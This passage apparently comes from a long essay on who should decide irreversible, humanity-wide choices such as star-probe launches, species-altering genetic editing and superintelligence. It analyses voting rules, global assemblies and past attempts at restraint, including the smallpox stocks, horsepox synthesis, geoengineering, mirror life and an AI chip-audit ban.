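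There is also a serious case for altering human nature. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral instincts evolved for small groups and may be too weak for a world of dangerous technology. If they are right, refusing to improve those instincts could itself lead to irreversible disaster. But someone would have to decide which motives are better, and no government should make that decision for humanity by starting a programme of moral improvement with its own country's children.

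Drugs, implants or other ways of modifying the brain could change motives faster than inherited genetic changes, since they would work on living adults. Their effects would not pass to descendants through DNA, and an adult who chooses a treatment and can stop it affects few other people. Compulsory treatment primarily wrongs the people who undergo it, so human rights law is the natural protection. It becomes a matter for humanity as a whole if it also makes a regime permanent by removing its subjects' ability to want a different one.

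### A separate human lineage

The molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined that wealthy parents would keep buying genetic advantages until humanity split into two species or subspecies, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". Annas and colleagues fear that the two groups would come to see each other as threats. The GenRich might enslave or kill people they considered inferior, and the naturals might strike first. Annas and colleagues call this potential for genocide predictable, and it is their main reason for treating genetic editing as a concern of the whole species.

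The prediction is less certain than they suggest. Groups stay one species as long as enough of their members have children together, and differences in wealth have rarely prevented that completely. People have also committed genocide against neighbours who were almost identical to them genetically, so the fear isn't foolish, but genocide doesn't require a biological difference.

A deliberate split of humanity would be much quicker. In principle, someone might rearrange or add chromosomes so that carriers could have healthy children only with one another. Carriers would pass the split on by having families, and nobody could undo it without committing a terrible wrong. Their existence would permanently change what everyone else means by humanity, and no country could contain the consequences. A small founding group would be enough, so the decision to create one should be reserved for humanity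 as a whole, however few children it involved.

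## Choosing who decides and by what rule

Annas and colleagues wanted a body representing everyone on the planet to decide whether to alter the human species, but their draft treaty did not set one up. Anyone setting up such a body would have to choose who votes, how many votes a proposal needs, and what to do about a member that is outvoted and acts anyway.

### Why the people affected should have a say

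Most arguments for a worldwide vote start from the all-affected principle, under which everyone a decision affects should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere from a base in Texas to cool the planet. This makes the climate milder in some places and storms worse in others. People abroad have no vote on the project, so one country sends soldiers.

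People often can't tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains. Suppose a council can approve a project that would change only Ann's life, or an alternative that would change only Ben's. If only the people actually affected may vote, Ann alone should have voted if the council approves the project, and Ben alone if it approves the alternative. It makes more sense to give both a vote, because the decision could affect either. But the council could have spent the same money on almost anything, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly everybody on Earth would therefore have a vote on nearly every decision, but he admitted that this was not feasible.

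Lagerspetz objects that the all-affected principle was supposed to show where one group of voters should end and another begin, and that Goodin's version can't do this. This is a serious problem for ordinary decisions, but it matters much less for a reserved decision, which has already passed a test showing that its effects reach everyone and that no smaller group could contain them. The rival all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a law binds, leads to the same voters, since a ban on launching probes would bind the whole world. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

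Including too many people can also do harm, even if those with no stake vote at random. Goodin argued that such votes are harmless because they cancel out, but they cancel only roughly. If a million people vote at random on a decision that matters to a thousand others, the margin among the random votes has a standard deviation of a thousand votes. Even if all thousand affected people voted the same way, they would win only about 84 percent of the time. Lagerspetz adds that real outsiders don't vote at random, because they bring prejudices and trivial interests. These are good reasons to keep the list of reserved decisions short.

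Even when a decision affects everyone, some people have more at stake. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland that once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on taxes paid, partly because richer people were thought to have more to lose. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, compares several ways of weighting votes, including a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. If only one reserved decision came up in a year, everyone could use all their voting power on it, and the result would be close to one person, one vote.

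Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, prefers one vote each for representatives who handle many different matters, so that people's stakes roughly balance out. A body that decided only about star probes and a few similar questions would not meet that condition. But a guaranteed exemption would protect a refugee who needs to leave the solar system much better than extra votes, since even a hundred would be negligible among billions.

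### What consent would require

If "approved by all" meant that each person had to agree, almost nothing would pass. Even if each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a proposal, independently of the others, it would fail 99.97 percent of the time.

A weaker standard requires only that people could agree. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz notes that this standard can cover people who are not yet born, because nobody has to cast a vote. But without a vote, somebody has to imagine the discussion, and they will probably find that it supports their own view.

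People can also consent to a rule before they know whether it will help or hurt them. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) suggests that a constitutional convention should set the voting threshold for cooling the planet well before any country threatens to do it. Consent given in advance is the most workable kind for reserved decisions, because someone who loses a vote on a launch may already have agreed to the procedure. Agreement is easiest to get early, before anyone has built a probe or profits from one.

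Consent to a procedure doesn't make every result acceptable. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that even if an ideal democracy let everyone vote, it would have to limit what they could vote on. For example, a worldwide majority could not consent on behalf of a minority to a treatment that changed what people in that minority want.

### Who should vote

The narrowest electorate consists of the agents capable of acting. Bostrom and colleagues note that these agents are often easy to identify, and any agreement will need their cooperation. But it seems odd to let two votes out of three settle a matter that will affect millions of other people, nearly all of whom object. Capable agents also tend to favour acting more than other people do.

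Some capable agents may not deserve a vote. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, five nations can each cool the planet. Four agree to obey a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will cool the planet whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others without giving up its own freedom to act, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept the results.

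Suppose, in the error model, that cooling would be harmful, with a value of −1. If all five nations obeyed the vote, cooling would go ahead about 3 percent of the time. If the fifth nation acts whenever it is in favour, the figure is 17 percent, whether or not it has a vote. If it is in favour, cooling happens whatever the result, and if it is against, cooling needs the support of three of the other four, whether the fifth votes no or the four vote without it and a tie counts as a refusal. Excluding the fifth nation therefore helps only if losing its vote, or something else it values, persuades it to comply.

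States are the most practical voters because they can sign treaties and send inspectors. But a government may not represent its people, and a vote by states gives a person in a small country far more weight than a person in a large one. Giving every living person an equal vote fits the all-affected principle best. However, nobody has ever held a worldwide referendum, and with billions of people voting, few would have much reason to study replication caps first. A randomly chosen group could take the time to study the question on everyone's behalf.

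Future people can't vote or choose anyone to vote on their behalf. Lagerspetz therefore thinks that appointing someone to speak for them may improve decisions but doesn't give them a right to take part. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Giving a representative votes in proportion to the number of future people would be a mistake, because that number depends on the decision. Supporters of a launch could claim trillions of votes for the people it would bring into existence.

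Digital minds would raise a different problem because they might be able to speak for themselves, but until there is an accepted test for a mind, a company could create both the voters and their opinions. Lagerspetz defends a weaker version of the all-affected principle, in which people significantly affected by a decision have a right to be heard, and perhaps to demand that others reconsider it. This version seems right for any digital minds that exist when humanity decides whether to allow mass copying. It would let them report harms that nobody else can see, without rewarding whoever made the most copies.

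### How many votes a proposal should need

Suppose five voters judge an action worth −1 or +1, with the same error distribution as in the model of the unilateralist's curse, so that each is right 84 percent of the time. The table shows how the results change as more votes are required.

| Votes needed out of five | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 58% | 99.99% |
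| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |

Unanimity nearly always prevents the harmful action, but it also creates a spoiler case, in which any one voter can veto the good action. At least one voter does so 58 percent of the time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have such a veto. Even if they cared only about the common good, they would block most good proposals if they were as fallible as these voters.

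The problem gets worse with more voters. Under unanimity, the good action passes 18 percent of the time with ten voters and 3 percent with twenty. If all 193 UN member states voted on a good proposal and each had a 99 percent chance of judging it correctly, they would all approve it only 14 percent of the time. The UN's committee on outer space, which has about 100 members, works by consensus. Consensus is somewhat easier to reach than unanimity because a doubtful member can stay silent, but one determined member can still block a decision.

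The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful action than to block a good one. Suppose that before the vote the action is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3, and each vote against divides them by the same number:

Odds that the action is good = 5.3^(votes for − votes against)

In a group of five, a three-to-two vote for an action gives odds of 5.3 to 1 that it is good, and a four-to-one vote gives odds of 149 to 1. The group should act only if the odds exceed the ratio of the loss from allowing a harmful action to the loss from blocking a good one. A simple majority is therefore the best rule if that ratio is up to about 5, a four-fifths majority if it is between 5 and 149, and unanimity only if it is higher.

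A ratio above 149 is not absurd for a probe launch, because a bad launch is permanent, while a good one that is rejected can be proposed again the next year. If voters' errors were independent from year to year, a harmful launch proposed every year for fifty years would have a 79 percent chance of passing at least once under majority rule and a 13 percent chance under a four-fifths rule. Because an irreversible proposal needs to pass only once, limiting how often it can return may protect people as much as raising the threshold does.

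Voting again later doesn't solve the problem with requiring unanimity, because voters who object one year usually object the next. A single mistaken or stubborn member with a veto could turn a delay into a permanent ban.

The formula depends on the margin in votes, so large groups need a smaller proportion than five voters do. In a group of 100, a vote of 52 to 48 gives odds of about 790 to 1. If voters made independent errors, a large assembly would hardly ever need more than a simple majority. But real voters share many of their errors, so a narrow win in a large assembly is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Shared errors and differences in what people value are both reasons to require more than a simple majority.

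### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman treats solar geoengineering as a "free-driver" problem. Countries do too little to cut emissions because cutting them is expensive and everyone shares the benefit. But reflecting sunlight might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a single medium-sized economy could do it. The country that wants the most cooling would then set the temperature for everyone.

His voters are not trying to estimate one true value. Each nation has its own preferred amount of cooling and loses something for every unit above or below it. Weitzman assumes that all nations suffer the same loss for each unit too much and the same, smaller loss for each unit too little. He then proves that total losses are lowest when the majority needed to increase the cooling is:

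Majority needed = loss per unit too much ÷ (loss per unit too much + loss per unit too little)

If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, increasing the cooling needs three-quarters of the votes, while decreasing it needs only a quarter.

Suppose five nations of equal population want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of cooling. A nation's harm is 3 for each unit of cooling above what it wants and 1 for each unit below.

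| Level of cooling | Total loss | How nations could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 10 | Nobody acts |
| 1 unit | 9 | Three-quarters rule |
| 2 units | 12 | Simple majority |
| 4 units | 30 | The keenest nation acts alone |

Under the three-quarters rule, four of the five nations vote to raise the cooling from 0 to 1, so the proposal passes. Three nations, or 60 percent, want to go on to 2, and one, or 20 percent, wants to go back to 0, so both of those proposals fail. The cooling stays at 1, the level with the lowest total loss.

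Weitzman would count votes by population. China and India together have about 35 percent of the world's people, so under a three-quarters rule they could block any increase or force a decrease. He chose the ratio of three behind this rule "somewhat arbitrarily", and said that a more cautious person might want four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. At the ratio of 149, the rule would require more than 99 percent, so about 55 million people could block a proposal.

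He calls his proposal naive and admits that there are few precedents for binding international votes. He also assumes in his proof that every nation weighs too much cooling against too little in the same way. A nation whose crops are failing in the heat might think too little cooling is much worse.

The model fits a probe launch less well, because a quarter of the votes can reduce next year's spraying but no vote can recall a probe. Losing that half of Weitzman's rule is a reason to set a higher threshold for a launch than for cooling. Three-quarters is therefore a sensible minimum for an irreversible choice, but a threshold near unanimity would need much stronger evidence that a wrong launch is hundreds of times worse than a missed one.

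Weitzman's later paper, *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), imagines a world assembly that sets a minimum carbon price by simple majority, with one vote per person. A different threshold from the one for cooling makes sense because countries left to themselves do too little about emissions and might do too much cooling.

### When voters disagree about values

If a launch wins by 52 votes to 48 and the voters disagree about facts, the 48 are probably mistaken and might later be glad they lost. If the voters disagree about values, nearly half of them permanently lose something they care about. A bigger majority would then mean that fewer people lose, though it would be no better evidence about a common truth.

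A high threshold for action favors the side that wants to leave things as they are. If 60 percent want to settle the galaxy and 40 percent want to leave it untouched, requiring a three-quarters vote to settle gives the 40 percent everything they want for as long as they stick together. But it gives the 60 percent a reason to make an offer, such as settling a tenth of the stars and leaving the rest alone. Under majority rule, they wouldn't need to offer anything.

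Voters could answer the factual questions separately from the decision to launch. They might decide by simple majority whether a replication cap would hold for a million years, because more independent judgments make the group more likely to get that question right. Approving a launch would then require three-quarters of the vote. This wouldn't separate facts from values perfectly, since people tend to believe the facts that suit them, but it would make it harder to present a disagreement about values as a technical doubt.

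With more than two options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Weitzman avoids this problem because his options lie on a line and each nation prefers levels closer to its favourite. A vote on how many years to delay a launch has the same form, but a vote on which values to program into the first probes does not, and whoever set its agenda could greatly influence the outcome.

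### What people have tried

In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* a global citizens' assembly on genome editing. At least 100 people from around the world, with no professional or campaigning interest in the subject, would learn about it and deliberate. The assembly would contribute to global rules but have no power to make them. The group also feared that scientists would move risky work to countries with weak regulation, which an advisory body could expose but not stop.

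The 2021 Global Assembly used a similar design for climate change. Its organisers picked places at random, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates there, and a lottery chose 100 members with a balance of age, sex and other characteristics. The members met online, with interpreters, for about 68 hours in total. They wrote a People's Declaration and presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments had not promised to act on it, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations. The organisers have since worked towards a permanent assembly linked to the yearly climate conferences.

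An assembly of 100 can show what ordinary people think after studying a question, but it is too small to settle a close one. If the world were split 55 to 45, the minority view would lead in a random sample of 100 about 13 percent of the time, and in a sample of 1,000 less than 0.1 percent of the time. A country of 10 million people would have about a one-in-nine chance of a seat in a random group of 100, and its citizens might not feel that anyone had spoken for them. In June 2015, a larger but shallower exercise brought together about 10,000 people in 76 countries, who spent one day discussing the same climate questions and voting on them. The organisers, led by the Danish Board of Technology, passed the results to the negotiators of the Paris Agreement.

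Official bodies mostly count votes by state. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and important questions need the support of two-thirds of those voting. The least populous two-thirds of the members contain only about 8 percent of the world's people, so a two-thirds vote can represent far less than a majority of humanity. Most of the assembly's resolutions are not binding.

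The International Seabed Authority comes closer to deciding on humanity's behalf. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, which international law classes as the common heritage of mankind. Each of its roughly 170 members has one vote in its assembly, but a smaller council of 36 decides on individual mining plans. If the authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the council must accept it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of several interest groups. A reserved decision would need the opposite default, because this one lets a minority approve an irreversible plan.

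The United States resembles the fifth nation in Bostrom and colleagues' example. It never joined the authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters.

A reserved decision could require two majorities. The Council of the European Union already does this for most of its laws, which need the support of at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the population. A worldwide version might require a majority of states and three-quarters of the population, counted through national votes or a large random assembly. This would prevent small countries from approving a proposal that most of the world's people opposed, and a few huge countries from approving one alone. A second requirement also makes good proposals easier to block, so there is a case for requiring no more than a simple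 majority of states.

### A world government

Some writers think no special-purpose body will be enough. In *Cosmos*, the astronomer Carl Sagan asked who speaks for Earth. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck, University of London, has argued for years that humanity needs an institution with the authority to answer. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, he treats this as essentially a political question that the technical achievements of space exploration can hide. *Who speaks for humanity?* (Crawford, Chon Torres and colleagues, 2021) considers a world space agency and a stronger United Nations, but concludes that the logic points to a federal world government with space exploration among its responsibilities. *Does the World Need a Government?* (Crawford, 2025) summarises a two-day meeting on the wider case for such a government and links humanity's survival on a fragile planet to stronger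 global institutions.

Because the government would be federal, member countries would keep power over their own affairs. Goodin proposes a similar structure, in which a higher tier of government handles only matters that cross borders and leaves the rest to smaller units. Such a government would have advantages over a body that handled only reserved decisions. It could put the results of its votes into effect, and because it would handle many subjects, a voter who lost on star probes might win on something else.

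But creating a world government could itself be irreversible, so the case for one has to rest on war, climate and poverty as well as on probes.

A treaty body with a short list of decisions and an expiry date would be easier to undo. Its first members could be the few states able to launch, provided they accepted votes from everyone else. It could require the same three-quarters majority to extend the list as to approve a launch. It would have no police, so a vote against a launch would stop the launch only if the states where companies build probes were willing to enforce the vote.

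## Making a ban hold: what past attempts show

Nobody has tried to stop a probe launch, so it is unclear whether the states where companies build probes would enforce a vote against one. But governments and scientists have tried to restrain other acts that are hard or impossible to undo. The longest-running attempt concerns the last samples of the smallpox virus.

### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign wiped it out, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still officially keep frozen virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk, Russia. Only the United States and Russia could destroy these stocks, but the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member state has a vote, claimed the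 authority to decide whether they should.

The two countries have kept their stocks of smallpox virus for 27 years past the 1999 date set for destroying them. The World Health Assembly set that date in 1996. When it came, the Assembly allowed the countries to keep the stocks until 2002 at the latest, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then authorised "further, temporary, retention" and named no new date. In 2011 the United States asked for five more years, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted the virus destroyed. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported that the Assembly postponed the decision for three years after two days of heated debate. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, with a review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

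One explanation is that waiting was worth it. Research with the live virus continued, and in July 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug against smallpox. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most of its scientific advisers still wanted live virus for developing a second drug that works differently. Most saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond studies already approved, and they were divided on whether diagnostic tests required it.

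The other explanation is that the countries holding the virus didn't want to give it up. Asher notes that a review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Smallpox eradication*, by the campaign group Global Health Watch, accuses the United States of commissioning a scientific study to justify a policy it had already chosen. Both explanations may be true. Under the 2002 resolution, the Assembly would set a date only when research allowed a consensus, so a country determined to keep the virus could postpone its destruction indefinitely.

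Delay leaves open the option of destroying the virus later, but the virus could escape in the meantime, and an escape could be as irreversible as destruction. If the chance of an escape were one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance since 1999 would be about 2.7 percent.

The agreement has still produced regular inspections. International experts visit both laboratories every two years, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to Russia in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026. Inspection is cheap because there are only two sites, and each government benefits from knowing that the other's stock is secure.

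Inspectors can check only the places they know about. In 2014, staff at a laboratory in Maryland found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus, including a previously unknown strain. WHO's inspection teams would not have found the vials, because they visit only the two laboratories officially allowed to keep the virus. Officials later destroyed the samples in front of witnesses.

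### One laboratory and the horsepox virus

A team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta then showed that scientists might be able to bring back a pox virus without a stored sample. The team made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't cause disease in people, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Nobody had seen horsepox in nature for decades, according to Yong in *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*.

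Evans described the work at a WHO meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

A month later, Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. If one scientist in 100 decides to pursue research that ought to be left alone, the restraint of the other 99 doesn't prevent the harm. The defence by Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, partly supports this reading. They argue that the world is full of talented scientists who don't need their paper as a blueprint, which would mean that many others could have done the work but had not.

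Those others may have lacked money or interest, in which case their inaction is weak evidence of whether the work was wise. Restraint also leaves few records. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published it.

The curse could operate again at publication. In the error model used earlier, a single journal has a 16 percent chance of wrongly accepting a moderately harmful paper, but the chance that at least one of three accepts it is about 40 percent. Journals reject papers for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rejections don't prove that two editors judged this one dangerous.

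Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce had obtained their institution's approvals and a legal review, had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper, and told WHO. But the bodies with power to stop them were all in Canada, and WHO's ban on making smallpox virus didn't cover the virus's harmless relative, so one country's procedures settled a question that concerned everyone.

Experts disagree about how much danger the horsepox paper added. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that it made smallpox technically easier to make and that its benefits didn't justify this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that recreating smallpox would still take great skill, more money and further development, but *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* argues that many molecular biologists could carry out the horsepox protocol.

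WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) reports that an advisory group concluded in 2015 that making the smallpox virus would become easier and cheaper. The Scientist reported a similar argument in 2014 from a group led by Inger Damon of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who thought it made final destruction "problematic". Her agency holds one of the two stocks, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but the horsepox work later made the argument harder to dismiss.

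If a skilled laboratory could rebuild the virus, destroying the vials would no longer be irreversible. Destroying them would still remove the risk of an escape from Atlanta or Novosibirsk, but it could not guarantee a world without smallpox. A worldwide rule now needs to cover making the virus, which far more than two parties may be able to do.

WHO prohibits any attempt to produce live smallpox virus from DNA, and allows only the two official laboratories to hold more than 20 percent of its genome. These rules are recommendations, which each country has to put into its own law. Noyce and Evans write that most biologists have never heard of them.

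### Altering the climate

In 2010, countries in the UN biodiversity treaty asked one another to allow no climate engineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision wasn't binding, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

Two years later, a company backed by the Haida village of Old Massett, on an island off western Canada, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped the plankton would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. It planned to sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide absorbed. The villagers had voted to fund the project. Most of the world learned of it from newspapers three months later, and Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year.

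In 2013, members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would ban ocean fertilisation except for approved research. It takes effect only when two-thirds of members formally accept the amendment, and more than a decade later only a handful had accepted it. Companies still didn't rush to copy the Haida project, most likely because buyers had little interest in credits for carbon that nobody could reliably measure.

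Private companies have since turned to the stratosphere. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in response, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". Matching the roughly 15 million tonnes of the gas that Mount Pinatubo released would take more than seven billion balloons carrying two kilograms each.

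Stardust, an Israeli-American company that raised $60 million in 2025, is more serious. It is developing its own reflective particles and says it would deploy them only for governments. That promise leaves the final decision to governments, but the company has a financial reason to want them to choose deployment.

Large-scale cooling would be easier to police than ocean fertilisation, because it would take a fleet of aircraft spraying particles for years. Other countries would see the flights, and the particles would fall out of the air within a year or two if the flights stopped. But the country responsible might be a nuclear power, or one whose farmers were dying of heat, and its neighbours could see the aircraft and still not know how to make it stop.

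### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that it might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either, so it might spread with little to stop it.

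Some of the people giving the warning had been working towards mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up the work. The group asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to support such research, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. It thought that creating one would take at least a decade.

Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In January 2026 the organisation that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, listed mirror life among its concerns and warned that countries had no agreed plan for it.

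Researchers have given up little by not making mirror organisms, because mirror-image molecules are useful on their own. The body breaks them down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs, and chemists can already make many of them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, could make these drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers now want to ban mirror ribosomes too, while others think a ban on mirror organisms is enough.

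Nobody can yet build the organism, so this doesn't prove that scientists can restrain themselves. But the warning came at a much better time than the outcry over He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies before most scientists knew he had tried to create them.

### Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American political strategist Steve Bannon. The chief executives of the leading AI companies didn't sign.

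The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 percent wanted development to continue as fast as possible. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and many respondents had probably thought little about the subject, so the poll is better evidence of broad unease than of firm support for a particular law. It also did not measure opinion in China, and a ban would not hold without China.

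Governments took smaller steps in 2026. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as a plan for companies to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. As of early October 2026, neither step obliged anyone to delay superintelligence.

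The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a possible binding agreement between the two countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the plan, the deal would have to work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so governments could control where new chips go. Inspectors could find most existing chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and trace others through sales records. Each country would then let the other audit its data centres.

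The project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way, and that a country training a dangerous AI on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second estimate depends on how fast AI methods improve. If they became three times as efficient every year and cheaters could use the improvements, in under four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the chips could at the start. A ban that counted chips but allowed unrestricted research into better methods might weaken quickly.

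China would have a reason to agree if it were losing the race, because an enforced tie would be better than defeat. The country in the lead has less reason, and in the plan the United States agrees because its president is unusually wise. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a deliberate assumption, with the other countries behaving more realistically. The plan depends most on whether an American president would accept a tie, which can't be determined from the scenario.

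### What made restraint hold

| Act | Who could do it | Could others see it coming? | Gain from acting alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the official smallpox stocks | Two states | Yes | Little | Neither has done it |
| Synthesising a pox virus | An uncertain number of skilled laboratories | Only if suppliers or colleagues noticed | A possible vaccine and scientific credit | One laboratory made horsepox |
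| Fertilising the ocean | Anyone with a ship and iron | Hardly | Carbon credits, if anyone would buy them | One village company did it, and few followed |
| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Medium-sized economies and larger | Yes | Large for a country suffering from heat | Only token releases |
| Building a mirror bacterium | Nobody yet | Partly | Little | Leading researchers stopped |
| Building superintelligence | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Largely, from the data centres | Potentially enormous | Companies are still trying |

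A ban is easier to negotiate and verify when few agents are capable of the banned act, but that doesn't make those agents want a ban. The few companies that might build superintelligence have data centres that are hard to hide, yet they continue working towards it. Thousands of people could afford the ship and iron needed to fertilise the ocean, but hardly any have done it. In these cases, the gain from acting alone seems to matter more than the number of agents.

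Six cases can't settle this, particularly when they differ so much and some are still under way. But they suggest that diplomats should try to reduce the reward for breaking a ban as well as the opportunity. For example, governments could refuse to recognise carbon credits from unapproved projects, or a company's claim to a star system it reached by an unapproved launch.

Verification also reduces the reward for cheating, since a cheater whose rival finds out within weeks gains only a few weeks' lead. This works much less well for acts that take effect at once, such as launching a probe or releasing an organism, so inspectors have to look for the preparations.

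Replicating star probes currently resemble mirror life in that nobody can build one, the profits are distant, and so few people understand the technology that they could meet in one room. The Outer Space Treaty shows that governments can agree on principles before companies have much to lose. The audits that Plan A proposes could also help enforce limits on digital minds, since anyone who wanted to run billions of them would need the chips those audits cover.

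### Why bans leak as tools get cheaper

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that technology could make bans of this kind fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

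His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so a few governments have been able to limit their spread. If physics had been different, a tiny number of murderous people could have destroyed city after city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to someone.

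The formula from the unilateralist's curse shows why cheap tools matter. Suppose each capable agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic act if nobody tries to stop it. The table gives the chance that at least one agent succeeds in a given year.

| Capable agents | No ban | Ban stops 90% of attempts | Ban stops 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
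| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

When the number of agents rises a hundredfold, a ban that stops 99 percent of attempts lets through as many as having no ban did before. Enforcement has to improve as fast as the technology spreads just to keep the risk constant.

Biotechnology has spread quickly. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years. GCSP (2022), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, estimates that if scientists publicly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, more than 1,000 people could assemble it. The paper therefore proposes a treaty against the experiments that would identify one, modelled on nuclear test bans. Such a treaty would restrict the laboratories that can do these experiments while they are still few, instead of trying to police everyone who could use the results.

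AI may follow the same course. Astral Codex Ten warns that systems that need city-sized data centres today may eventually run on a university department's equipment, and anyone could then hide enough equipment to run one. AI would also make cheating easier in other fields. For example, someone might use AI tools developed to cure cancer to make a mirror organism.

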